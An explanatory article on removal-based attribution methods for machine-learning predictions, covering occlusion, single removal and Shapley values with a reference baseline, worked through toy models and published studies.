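# Attribution by removing inputs: single removal and Shapley values with a reference baseline

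## What does it mean to explain a prediction by removing inputs?

Removal-based attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An analyst replaces parts of the input with substitute values, runs the model again, and uses the changes in its output to score each part. Some of the demand for these scores comes from the law. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) cite the "right to explanation" in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and the adverse action notices that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send to applicants they turn down.

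In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) trained a small model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model takes ten numbers for each patient (age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements) and predicts a single number, which measures how far the disease will have progressed a year later. The average is about 154. Suppose the model predicts 200 for a particular patient. Explaining that prediction means identifying which of the ten numbers account for the extra 46.

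This model is linear, so each input's contribution can be calculated without a special method. The model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Seven of the ten coefficients are zero. Body mass index has a coefficient of 399, so its contribution is 399 times the patient's value. As Chen and colleagues note, this calculation implicitly compares the patient with someone whose value is zero. An analyst might prefer to compare with an average patient or a healthy one.

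Most models in use are harder to read. A neural network, or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees, performs so many operations that an analyst can learn little about any one prediction from its parameters. But the analyst can still run the model, remove an input, and see how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this idea to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" and to what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, in which people imagine an event without one of its circumstances and judge whether it would have turned out the same.

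Removing inputs is a way to explain what caused the model's output, which may have little to do with causes in the world. Sundararajan and Najmi's model accounts for 35% of the variation in disease progression, so even a perfect explanation of why it predicted 200 could leave a doctor with a poor idea of why the patient is getting worse.

### Why a removed input needs a substitute

An element is a unit of the input that the analyst keeps or removes as a whole, such as a table column, a pixel, an image patch, a word or a passage. The number of elements is d, which is ten for the diabetes patients. For an image, the analyst has to choose between pixels and patches. Patches give fewer elements and a coarser explanation. The input whose prediction needs explaining is x, which Sundararajan and Najmi call the explicand.

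A trained model is a function with a fixed number of inputs, and most models cannot run with one missing. A decision tree that reaches a test on body mass index has no branch to follow if the value is missing. Dropping the body mass index term from the linear model gives the same result as entering a body mass index of zero, so an analyst who does this has chosen a substitute value without noticing.

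Text seems to allow removal without replacement. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) observes that words can be deleted from a sentence, whereas removing an object from a photograph means putting other pixels, such as black ones, in its place. Some early methods avoided replacement by training a separate model for every subset of the elements, which takes 1,024 models for ten elements. Covert and colleagues point out that the predictions for partial inputs then no longer come from the model the analyst set out to explain.

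So the analyst needs substitute values. The simplest source is a second complete input, the baseline x', such as an average patient, an all-black image or a row of zeros. Removing an element means replacing its value with the corresponding value in x'.

A coalition S is a set of elements that keep their explicand values while all the others take baseline values. The value function v(S) gives the model's output for each coalition:

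v(S) = f(x_S; x'_rest)

Here f is the model, x_S stands for the explicand's values on the elements in S, and x'_rest stands for the baseline's values everywhere else. The analyst copies the baseline, overwrites the elements in S with the explicand's values, and evaluates the model on the resulting hybrid. Each evaluation is a model call, the unit in which the literature usually measures computation. The coalition of all elements gives the original prediction f(x), and the empty coalition gives f(x'). Every other coalition uses a constructed input that mixes the explicand and the baseline. There are 2^d coalitions, since each of the d elements is either in or out.

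The vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups of players create value and divide it. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees S turn up that day. The analogy is limited because a company still has a profit when half its staff are absent, but a model with half its inputs missing has no output until someone chooses what replaces them. The baseline supplies those replacements, so it is part of the question being asked, and changing it can change the explanation of the same prediction.

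Three more terms describe what happens to v as elements come and go.

The marginal contribution of element i to a coalition S is v(S with i) − v(S), the change in v when i joins. It can differ between coalitions, just as an employee may contribute a lot when a particular colleague is present and nothing otherwise.

An interaction is an effect of several elements together that is not the sum of their separate effects. For two elements i and j, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, take the effect of adding both to a coalition S and subtract the effect of adding each alone, which works out to

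v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

If the two elements' effects add up, the result is zero. When both raise the output, a positive result means their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects (synergy), and a negative result means they partly duplicate each other (redundancy).

A method satisfies completeness if its final scores add up to f(x) − f(x'), and not every method does. Game theorists call this property efficiency. Sundararajan and Najmi treat it as part of the problem, since the aim is to divide the whole difference in prediction between the explicand and the baseline among the elements. With the average patient as the baseline, ten complete scores for the patient above would sum to 46.

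### The three choices behind every method

Covert and colleagues examined 26 published explanation methods, many of which look unrelated, and found that three choices are enough to specify each one: how it removes elements, which output it measures, and how it summarizes the effects. Any way of removing elements can be combined with any output and any summary, which let the researchers build and compare more than 60 further methods.

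Methods differ most in how they remove inputs. Some put in zeros or another default value. Others average the output over many values drawn from a dataset, or use a generative model to fill the gap with something plausible. Covert and colleagues set a minimum requirement for all of these methods: the output for a coalition must not depend on the values of the elements outside it. A fixed baseline meets this requirement, but blurring part of an image does not, because a large shape such as a mountain is still visible and the model can still respond to it. A substitute can meet the requirement and still be a poor one. A patient assembled from two other patients, or a photograph with a black square in it, may resemble nothing in the training data, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes unreliable scores that arise when analysts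 probe models with such inputs.

The diabetes model has only one output to measure, but a classifier has several. The analyst normally picks one class and measures either its probability p or its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The choice of scale can matter a good deal. Suppose removing one element lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.95, and removing a different element from a different input lowers it from 0.55 to 0.51. On the probability scale, both effects are 0.04. In log-odds, the first drop is about 1.65 and the second about 0.16, a tenfold difference. Some methods instead use the model's error against the true answer, so their scores measure how much an element made the prediction more correct, whether it pushed the output up or down.

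A list of 2^d outputs is too long to be useful, so it has to be summarized. Single removal measures how much the output falls when one element is removed and all the others are kept. The Shapley value averages an element's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other elements. A method can also average the output over coalitions that contain the element, or skip the scores and return a small set of elements that is enough to keep the output high.

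The table classifies seven methods by these choices. Those with "SHAP" in their names belong to a family that became popular through the shap software package.

| Method | What replaces a removed element | Output measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | Prediction | Single removal |
| RISE | Zero | Prediction | Mean output over coalitions that contain the element |
| PredDiff | Values likely given the kept elements | Prediction | Single removal |
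| Baseline Shapley | The value in one fixed baseline | Prediction | Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP | Values drawn from the data | Prediction | Shapley value |
| LossSHAP | Values likely given the kept elements | Error on one prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Values drawn from the data | Error over a whole dataset | Single removal |

Six of the seven methods are among the 26 that Covert and colleagues cover. Sundararajan and Najmi define and recommend the seventh, Baseline Shapley, which combines a default value with the Shapley value. Covert and colleagues' grid of removal choices and summaries has no method in the square for that combination.

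Much of the disagreement between methods comes from the three choices in this grid. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) restates them as masking, behavior and interaction operators. It compares three summaries in particular: an element's effect when it is the only one present, its Shapley value, and its effect when everything else is present. It proves that if two explanations remove elements in the same way and measure the same output, any difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interactions. The three summaries therefore agree exactly on a model without interactions.

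Other attribution methods score the parts of an input using gradients, without removing anything. A gradient is the list of rates at which the model's output changes as each input value changes by a tiny amount.

### Models F and G

Two toy models, small enough to work through by hand, isolate the effect of an interaction. Each has three elements, a, b and c:

F = 2a + 6bc

G = 2a + 6(b + c − bc)

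The baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the explicand is (1, 1, 1), so an element in the coalition has the value 1 and a removed element has the value 0. For the coalition of a and c, for example, the input is (1, 0, 1). F then gives 2 + 6 × 0 × 1 = 2, and G gives 2 + 6 × (0 + 1 − 0) = 8. Eight model calls for each model fill in the whole value function:

| Coalition | none | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
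|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v for F | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| v for G | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

In both models, element a adds 2 to any coalition it joins. The models differ in how b and c contribute. In F, neither b nor c adds anything alone, but together they add 6. In G, either one is enough, and adding the other has no further effect. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, calls the first pattern an AND-type relation and the second an OR-type relation.

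The marginal contributions of c show the same thing. In F, c adds 0 to the empty coalition and 6 to the coalition with only b. In G, it adds 6 to the empty coalition and 0 to the coalition with only b. The interaction of b and c is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6 in F and 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6 in G. Both values stay the same when a is present.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 8 at the explicand, so complete scores must add up to 8 for either model. The models also agree when only a is present and when only b and c are present. They differ only on the four coalitions that contain exactly one of b and c.

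Whether a pair counts as AND or OR depends on the baseline as well as the formula. If we swap the baseline and the explicand in F, so that (1, 1, 1) is the baseline and (0, 0, 0) is the explicand, the output starts at 8. Setting either b or c to zero then lowers the output by 6 points, and setting the other to zero as well lowers it no further. The pair has changed from AND to OR, even though the formula is the same.

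A single score per element cannot express this distinction, and the problem also occurs outside toy models. Oh fitted six types of model to eight real tabular datasets and labeled how each element acted in each explained prediction, such as standalone, amplified by the others, or redundant. Among pairs of elements with nearly identical SHAP scores, between 45% and 57% had different labels. The exact share depends on the thresholds Oh chose for what counts as a relevant effect, but even a much lower share would mean that elements with nearly identical scores often act differently.

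## What does removing one input at a time measure?

Single removal is the cheapest way to score the elements of an input. Its formula is:

score of i = f(x) − f(x with element i set to its baseline value)

In terms of coalitions, the score for element i is v(all) − v(all except i), which is its marginal contribution to the largest coalition that lacks it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this score as an estimate of the Shapley value from only one coalition. Given the rest of the input, a positive score means that i raised the output, and a negative score means that i lowered it.

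Removing one element at a time takes d + 1 model calls, one for the explicand and one for each removal. For the diabetes patient, that makes 11 calls, while computing the full value function takes 1,024. With twenty elements instead of ten, single removal would take 21 calls and the full value function about a million. Single removal involves no random sampling, so two analysts who use the same model, explicand and baseline get the same scores.

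### From table columns to pixels and words

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, applied the idea to classifiers for tabular data. They removed one column's value by averaging the prediction over the values the column could take, and scored the column by the difference between that average and the original prediction. The procedure needs only the model's output probabilities, so it works for both neural networks and random forests. They found that the scores closely followed what the models had learned.

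In image recognition, this method is called occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an image classifier on 1.3 million photographs and tested whether it recognized objects directly or from their surroundings. They slid a grey square across a test image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was hidden but the ball was visible, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, covering the wheel had the largest effect, although the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the classifier does locate objects. They showed maps for three images, which establish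 that the classifier can depend on the object but are too few to estimate how often it does.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did the same for language. They deleted words from sentences, and also set to zero individual hidden units and individual dimensions of the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. Their score was the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label, averaged over examples. They tested recurrent networks, including LSTMs, which have gates that control what the network retains, and bidirectional LSTMs, which run over the sentence in both directions. On film reviews, erasing "wonderful" scored 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, 3.3 in a one-directional LSTM and 0.7 in a plain recurrent network. The models' accuracies fall in the same order, at 52.6%, 50.1% and 45.3%.

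Some words scored below zero because the model did better without them. In the unfavorable review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" had the most negative score. In a favorable review that urged readers to "skip work to see it", the most negative score went to "skip". Li and colleagues used these cases to diagnose errors in which the model treated words as signs of praise or blame even though the context had changed their meaning.

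### Why the scores do not add up

F outputs 8 at the explicand. Removing a lowers the output to 6, so a scores 2. Removing either b or c alone lowers it to 2, so each scores 6. The scores sum to 14, although the output rises by only 8 from the baseline to the explicand.

For G, removing a still lowers the output by 2 points, and removing only b or only c doesn't change it. The scores are 2, 0 and 0, which sum to 2.

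In F, single removal counts a joint effect twice. Removing either b or c loses all 6 points, so each gets a score of 6. The overcount grows with the size of the group. If a model output 8 only when ten elements were all present, and 0 otherwise, each element would score 8 and the scores would total 80.

In G, b and c each score zero because either one can make up for the loss of the other. An analyst who saw only the scores might conclude that neither contributed to the prediction, although together they account for three-quarters of the change in output.

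Both failures occur because single removal counts some terms more than once. We can write any value function as a constant plus a sum of terms, one for each group of elements, where a term counts only if its whole group is present. F has a term of 2 for a and a term of 6 for the pair b and c. Multiplying out G gives 2 for a, 6 for b, 6 for c and −6 for the pair. Removing an element deletes every term that involves it, so each term enters the score of every element in its group. Counting the pair's term twice raises F's total from 8 to 14 and lowers G's from 8 to 2. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves a similar result for images, where a patch's occlusion score includes every interaction term that involves the pixels in it.

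Li and colleagues found that in models built on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, dimension 31 had by far the highest score on almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the models, dimension 26 became dominant instead. Removing both and retraining did not reduce accuracy. Both dimensions track how common a word is, and the models could evidently get that information, or something equally useful, from other dimensions. A high score therefore shows that a particular trained model relies on an element, but not that the element carries information a model couldn't find in the others.

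### How patch size and stride change an occlusion map

An occlusion map depends on the patch size and the stride, which is the distance the patch moves between positions.

Patch size determines what counts as one element. If b and c in the toy models are neighboring pixels and we cover them with a single patch, the output falls from 8 to 2 in both F and G. The patch therefore scores 6, and with 2 for a the total is the correct 8. An interaction between pixels in the same patch is counted once, while one between pixels in different patches is counted more than once and, if negative, can cancel their scores. Changing the patch size changes which interactions are counted once, so a map made with large patches isn't necessarily a blurred version of a map made with small ones. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found this with a photograph of an elephant, where results at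 different patch sizes were not simple averages of one another. Removing even a single pixel had some effect on the prediction, but the positive and negative scores at that size were hard to interpret.

*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) found that larger patches made it harder to separate the contributions of different components when diagnosing machine faults. *Grad-CAM* (2016) includes occlusion maps with masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and describes 35 pixels as a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. When *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) explained a "match stick" prediction with several patch sizes, the region marked as evidence around the flame grew with the patch. A reader could easily mistake this effect of patch size for a fact about the classifier. *SAM* also found that average accuracy over a dataset did not reveal how much individual maps changed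 with such settings, across the attribution methods it tested.

The stride sets the number of model calls. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used a 29-pixel patch on images 224 pixels wide. Moving the patch one pixel at a time would have required 196 × 196 = 38,416 positions per image, which was too slow, so the researchers used a stride of 3. That gave a map of 66 × 66 = 4,356 scores, which they enlarged to the size of the image.

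When the stride is smaller than the patch, the patches overlap, and each pixel's score is usually the average over the patches that contain it. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) moved 50-pixel patches in steps of 25, so most pixels received the average of four scores. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) moved a 5-pixel window one pixel at a time, which averages 25 scores for each pixel away from the edges. Averaging makes the map smoother but can also make it look more finely resolved than the patches that produced it.

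Occlusion needs few model calls when the patches don't overlap. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) used it as a comparison method, with both patch and stride set to one-seventh of the image's side. That takes 49 patches and 50 model calls for an image of any size. But on an image 8,192 pixels wide, each patch would be about 1,170 pixels across, and the map could not show where within that square the evidence lay.

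### Adding one element to the baseline

The reverse procedure, single addition, starts from the baseline and sets one element at a time to its explicand value. The score for element i is f(x' with element i set to its explicand value) − f(x'). Computing all d scores also takes d + 1 model calls. The scores are 2, 0 and 0 for F, and 2, 6 and 6 for G.

| Procedure | Model | a | b | c | Sum of scores | Actual change in output |
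|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | F | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Single removal | G | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Single addition | F | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Single addition | G | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 8 |

Switching from single removal to single addition replaces one error with the other. Single addition keeps only the terms that belong to one element, so it misses F's joint effect and counts G's shared effect twice.

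Running both removal and addition is more informative and takes 2d + 2 calls. Element a scores 2 either way. In F, element b scores 6 on removal and 0 on addition, which means it was necessary for the prediction but had no effect alone. In G the scores are reversed, because b was sufficient alone but not necessary. By Herbinger and colleagues' result, an element whose two scores differ takes part in an interaction. Equal scores don't rule out interactions, since a positive interaction with one element can cancel a negative interaction with another.

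### What a single-removal score is good for

Single removal measures only whether the output depends on an element having its actual value instead of its baseline value, with everything else unchanged. It measures this exactly. For b in G, there is no such dependence, so a score of zero is correct. However, a score of zero does not show that an element is irrelevant, and the scores are not shares of a total.

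Many practical questions are only about the effect of removing one input. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the classifier would still recognize the dog with its face covered, and they did not need the scores to sum to any particular total. An applicant who asks whether a lender's model would have approved the loan if one entry on the form had been different is also asking about a single removal, with the alternative entry as the baseline.

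Single removal also distinguishes F from G, whereas the Shapley values are 2, 3 and 3 for both. If an analyst needs to know whether a prediction would change if b were removed, the relevant scores are the single-removal scores for b, which are 6 in F and 0 in G.

An element can score zero either because the model does not use it or because another element makes up for its removal. Removing one element at a time cannot distinguish these cases, but removing pairs sometimes can. For example, taking b and c out of G together lowers the output by 6. However, ten elements form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and removing pairs is not enough when any one of three elements can maintain the output by itself.

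Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the model's answer. There are too many combinations to test them all, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to pick the words. The reward for changing the answer shrank as the number of deleted words grew. On hotel reviews, the second model picked out phrases about the relevant aspect of the hotel, such as the rooms or the service. This search can find words that matter only as a group, but it does not guarantee that the set is the smallest.

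### Leave-one-out against the Shapley value

Single removal clearly fails on redundant inputs in a toy model, but this is little evidence of how often it fails in practice. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches text relevant to a question and passes it to a language model. The paper's method discards unhelpful sentences before the language model reads them. Its value function is a small neural network, with about 3 million parameters, that takes the question and a set of sentences and scores how useful the set is. The network accepts sets of any size, so a removed sentence doesn't need a substitute.

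They compared the two scoring methods by changing only the attribution rule and keeping the network and its text representations fixed. One version used single removal, which they call leave-one-out. The other estimated Shapley values by adding the sentences in random orders (50 by default) and averaging each sentence's marginal contributions. They evaluated both with AUC, the probability that a sentence labeled as supporting the answer ranks above a distractor.

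| Dataset | AUC, Shapley | AUC, leave-one-out | Seconds, Shapley | Seconds, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.7835 | 0.7789 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| MS MARCO (full) | 0.7729 | 0.7726 | 89.6 | 47.2 |
| MS MARCO (8k cache) | 0.7202 | 0.7175 | 72.8 | 66.6 |

The accuracies are almost identical, even though the setup, if anything, favored the Shapley value, because the network was trained to give supporting sentences higher Shapley scores than distractors. The difference in time is small for a method that averages over 50 orders, but each call here goes to a tiny network. The extra calls would take much longer with a large language model as the value function.

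A second test hid five relevant sentences in a long text and measured the share that remained when the pruner kept 10%, 20% or 30% of the text. Leave-one-out averaged 0.685. The Shapley version averaged 0.655 with 50 random orders and needed 500 to match leave-one-out, at 0.687. With 1,000 orders it averaged 0.688. At the 30% setting, leave-one-out recovered 0.874, more than any of the Shapley runs. Leave-one-out scores have no sampling noise. When few sentences repeat each other, that may matter more than the method's failure to account for redundancy.

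Chen, Hou and colleagues also constructed a case in which sentences do repeat each other. The question asks for the current standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Two of the ten sentences give the new dose of 8 mg, and two others name Gu Ning as the issuer. Leave-one-out scores the dose sentences 0 and 0.1 and the issuer sentences 0 and −0.1, about the same as a sentence on hallway lighting (−0.1). The Shapley scores are 0.7 and 0.8 for the dose sentences and 0.5 for each issuer sentence. A sentence withdrawing the old 5 mg rule has no duplicate and scores high under both methods, at 1.2 and 1.3.

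If the pruner kept five sentences, the Shapley scores would select exactly the five useful ones. Leave-one-out would give two useful sentences and three irrelevant ones the same score of zero. It would have to choose three of its five sentences from that tie, and could lose the issuer's name altogether. The researchers designed this example to make leave-one-out fail, and the benchmark results suggest that such duplicates rarely determined the ranking in the benchmark. Duplicates would be more common in a system that retrieves the same fact from several documents.

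A pruner can avoid much of the problem by deleting one sentence at a time and recomputing the scores after each deletion. Once one of the two dose sentences is deleted, the other is the only source for the dose and its score should rise, just as c in G scores 6 once b is removed. This takes up to about d²/2 calls instead of d + 1, or roughly 50 instead of 11 for the ten sentences in the example.

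## How does the Shapley value share credit over all combinations?

In G, element c adds nothing to the output if b is already present and 6 points if b is absent. Single removal measures only the first case and single addition only the second, while the Shapley value averages over both. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns together.

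To calculate the Shapley value, we start from the baseline and choose an order for the elements. We then switch them one at a time to their explicand values and record how much the output changes at each step. Each change is the element's marginal contribution to the coalition of elements that came before it. The changes always add up to f(x) − f(x') because each step begins where the previous one ended.

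How the total divides depends on the order, though. In F, whichever of b and c comes later gets all 6 points, and in G, whichever comes earlier gets them. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all d! possible orders (d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d). Three elements have six orders:

| Order | a in F | b in F | c in F | a in G | b in G | c in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
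| a, b, c | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| b, a, c | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| c, b, a | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The scores are 2, 3 and 3 for both models, and they add up to the correct 8.

Political scientists use the same calculation to measure voting power. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes a 100-seat parliament in which 51 votes pass a bill. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. The parties enter a room in random order, and the party whose arrival creates a majority gets all the credit. The large party gets the credit only if it arrives third or fourth, because it has just 48 seats with one small party, and four small parties already have 52 without it. This happens in a third of the orders, so the large party's Shapley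 value is 1/3, and each small party's is 2/15. If instead two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each, every one-seat party gets 0.1, ten times its share of the seats, because either large party can reach 51 with three one-seat parties instead of the other large party.

### The same average as a sum over coalitions

Different orders often measure the same thing. The orders a, b, c and b, a, c both add c to the coalition of a and b. Grouping the orders by the coalition S that comes before element i gives the usual formula:

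score of i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of elements in S. The members of S can come before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining d − |S| − 1 elements can follow it in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. Multiplying these two counts and dividing by d! gives the coalition's weight, which is the probability that a random order puts exactly the members of S before i.

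For element c, the sum has four terms:

| Coalition before c | Weight | Change in F | Change in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0 | 6 |
| a | 1/6 | 0 | 6 |
| b | 1/6 | 6 | 0 |
| a and b | 1/3 | 6 | 0 |

In F the score is 6/6 + 6/3 = 3, and in G it is 6/3 + 6/6 = 3.

The weights are unequal because there are more coalitions of some sizes than of others. An element is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so each coalition size has a total weight of 1/d. With ten elements, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while the 126 coalitions of four elements share 1/10 among them. The single-removal score and the single-addition score are both terms in this sum, each with weight 1/d. Together they make up two-thirds of the total weight when there are three elements, but only 2% when there are a hundred.

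The formula also saves computation. Ten elements have 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 coalitions. The number of coalitions still doubles with every added element, so analysts usually estimate the sum for larger inputs.

### Splitting each interaction equally

A quicker way to find the scores also explains why F and G get the same ones. As with single removal, we write the value function as a constant plus one term for each group of elements. Game theorists call a group's term its Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. It equals the group's value as a coalition, minus the constant and the dividends of all smaller groups inside it. For the group of b and c in G, the dividend is 6 − 0 − 6 − 6 = −6.

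The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its group. This is because, when elements are added in a random order, a group's dividend is added when its last member joins, and each member is equally likely to be last. An element's score is therefore its own dividend, plus half the dividend of every pair it belongs to, a third of the dividend of every triple, and so on. The score of b is 3 in both F, where its own dividend is 0 and the pair's is 6, and G, where its own is 6 and the pair's is −6.

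Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, started from the equal split and proved that it produces the Shapley value. They reasoned that the members of a group are equally responsible for an interaction because it would not exist without them. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) treats the equal split as one choice among many. Any nonnegative shares that add up to 1 within each group also give complete scores. If b takes two-thirds of every dividend it shares with c, F scores 2, 4 and 2, and G scores 2, 2 and 4. These scores distinguish the two models, but b and c have identical roles in each formula, so their scores differ only because of the analyst's choice of shares.

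With equal shares, a reader cannot tell from the scores whether b and c are both needed, as in F, or either suffices, as in G. The scores don't even reveal whether b and c interact, because the linear model 2a + 3b + 3c also gets scores of 2, 3 and 3. Sundararajan and Najmi describe attributions as a "forced linearization" of the model, and here that linearization is the same for F and G. But removing b from the explicand lowers the output by 6 in F, 0 in G and 3 in the linear model.

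### Scores for pairs of elements

An analyst can recover the missing information by scoring pairs as well as single elements. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in 1999, averages the interaction of two elements over the coalitions of the others. The interaction of b and c is the same whether or not a is present, so their index is +6 for F, −6 for G and 0 for 2a + 3b + 3c.

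*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) explains the index for a pair as the change in one element's Shapley value when the other is present instead of absent. In F, the Shapley value of c is 6 when we hold b at its explicand value and 0 when we hold b at its baseline value, so the index is +6. In G, the two values are 0 and 6, so the index is −6.

An index that scores pairs must also share out the dividends of larger groups. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) writes two indices in terms of dividends, which makes them easy to compare. Suppose three elements add 6 to the output only when all three are present. The Shapley interaction index gives each of the three pairs half of this dividend, so the pairs' scores add up to 9. The later Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair a third, so the scores add up to 6.

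When the Shapley-Taylor index covers single elements and pairs, its scores for F are 2, 0 and 0 for the elements and 6 for the pair of b and c. Its scores for G are 2, 6 and 6 for the elements and −6 for the pair. Both sets add up to 8, and a reader could reconstruct either model from its scores. The drawback is that there are so many pairs to list. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* also found that interactions in neural networks are sparse. Where that holds, an analyst could list only the largest few and lose little information.

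### The axioms and Shapley's theorem

Shapley did not justify his value by pointing to the average over orders. He listed properties that a fair division should have and proved that only one rule has them all. In the usual modern version there are four. Each of them excludes some rule that satisfies the other three:

| Property | Requirement | A rule that fails only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to v(all) − v(none) | Single removal |
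| Dummy | An element that never changes v scores zero | Divide the total equally among all elements |
| Symmetry | Two elements that add the same amount to every coalition get equal scores | Use one fixed order |
| Linearity | The scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of their separate scores | Divide the total equally among elements that are not dummies |

The diabetes model's seven columns with zero coefficients are dummies. Elements b and c are symmetric in both F and G. Adding F and G gives 4a + 6b + 6c, whose scores of 4, 6 and 6 are the sums of the separate scores, as linearity requires. Linearity is useful for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, because an analyst can score each tree and average the results.

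The uniqueness theorem follows from the dividends. If a value function has a single term, worth t when every member of a group is present, then elements outside the group are dummies and score zero. The members are symmetric, so they score the same, and by completeness each must get t divided by the size of the group. Every other value function is a sum of such terms, plus a constant that affects no score, so by linearity its scores are the sums of the scores from each term. The four properties therefore allow only one set of scores, which splits each dividend equally among the members of its group.

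Shapley's own version had three axioms. According to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, the first covered both completeness and dummies by requiring that if the members of a group determine v by themselves, their scores add up to that group's value.

Serrano finds the theorem surprising because, with the possible exception of the dummy property, nothing in the axioms hints at marginal contributions. He also considers linearity the weakest of the axioms as a principle of fairness, since it mainly keeps the mathematics simple. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that linearity can be replaced. He kept completeness and symmetry and added strong monotonicity, which requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's score must be at least as large too. The Shapley value is again the only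 rule that meets these conditions. Linearity seems easier to defend for models than for groups of people, because many models are sums of smaller ones.

### From game theory to machine learning

Before anyone applied the Shapley value to single predictions, statisticians used it to divide a regression's overall fit to a dataset among its inputs. They did this by retraining the model on different subsets of those inputs.

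Štrumbelj and Kononenko came to the Shapley value through the failures of single removal. Their example was the logical expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. Single removal would give both values a score of zero, as it does for b and c in G. In 2009, they and Robnik-Šikonja proposed comparing all subsets of the inputs, and retrained the classifier for each subset. In a 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided retraining by averaging the model's output over all the values a removed input could take, and proved that the resulting scores were Shapley values. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, credits the 2010 paper with introducing Shapley values for individual predictions.

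They tested the method on eight types of classifier and 23 datasets. One example was a woman traveling third class on the Titanic. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats each input as separate evidence, gave her a 67% chance of survival. A neural network gave her a lower chance. The scores showed that the difference came from her third-class ticket, which counted much more heavily against her in the network. In another test, a classifier had overfitted a dataset with nothing to learn. The scores showed the spurious patterns it had found, since the method explains a model's predictions whether or not they are right.

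A second paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, in 2014, included the result that, for linear models with independent inputs, an input's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For the diabetes patient, body mass index would score 399 times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Later accounts disagree about how the 2014 method replaces removed values. Sundararajan and Najmi describe it as assuming that all values are equally likely, while Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe it as sampling from the training data.

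Lundberg and Lee's paper introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It developed an idea from *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which extended the method of Štrumbelj and his colleagues. Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing methods all approximate a prediction in the same form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

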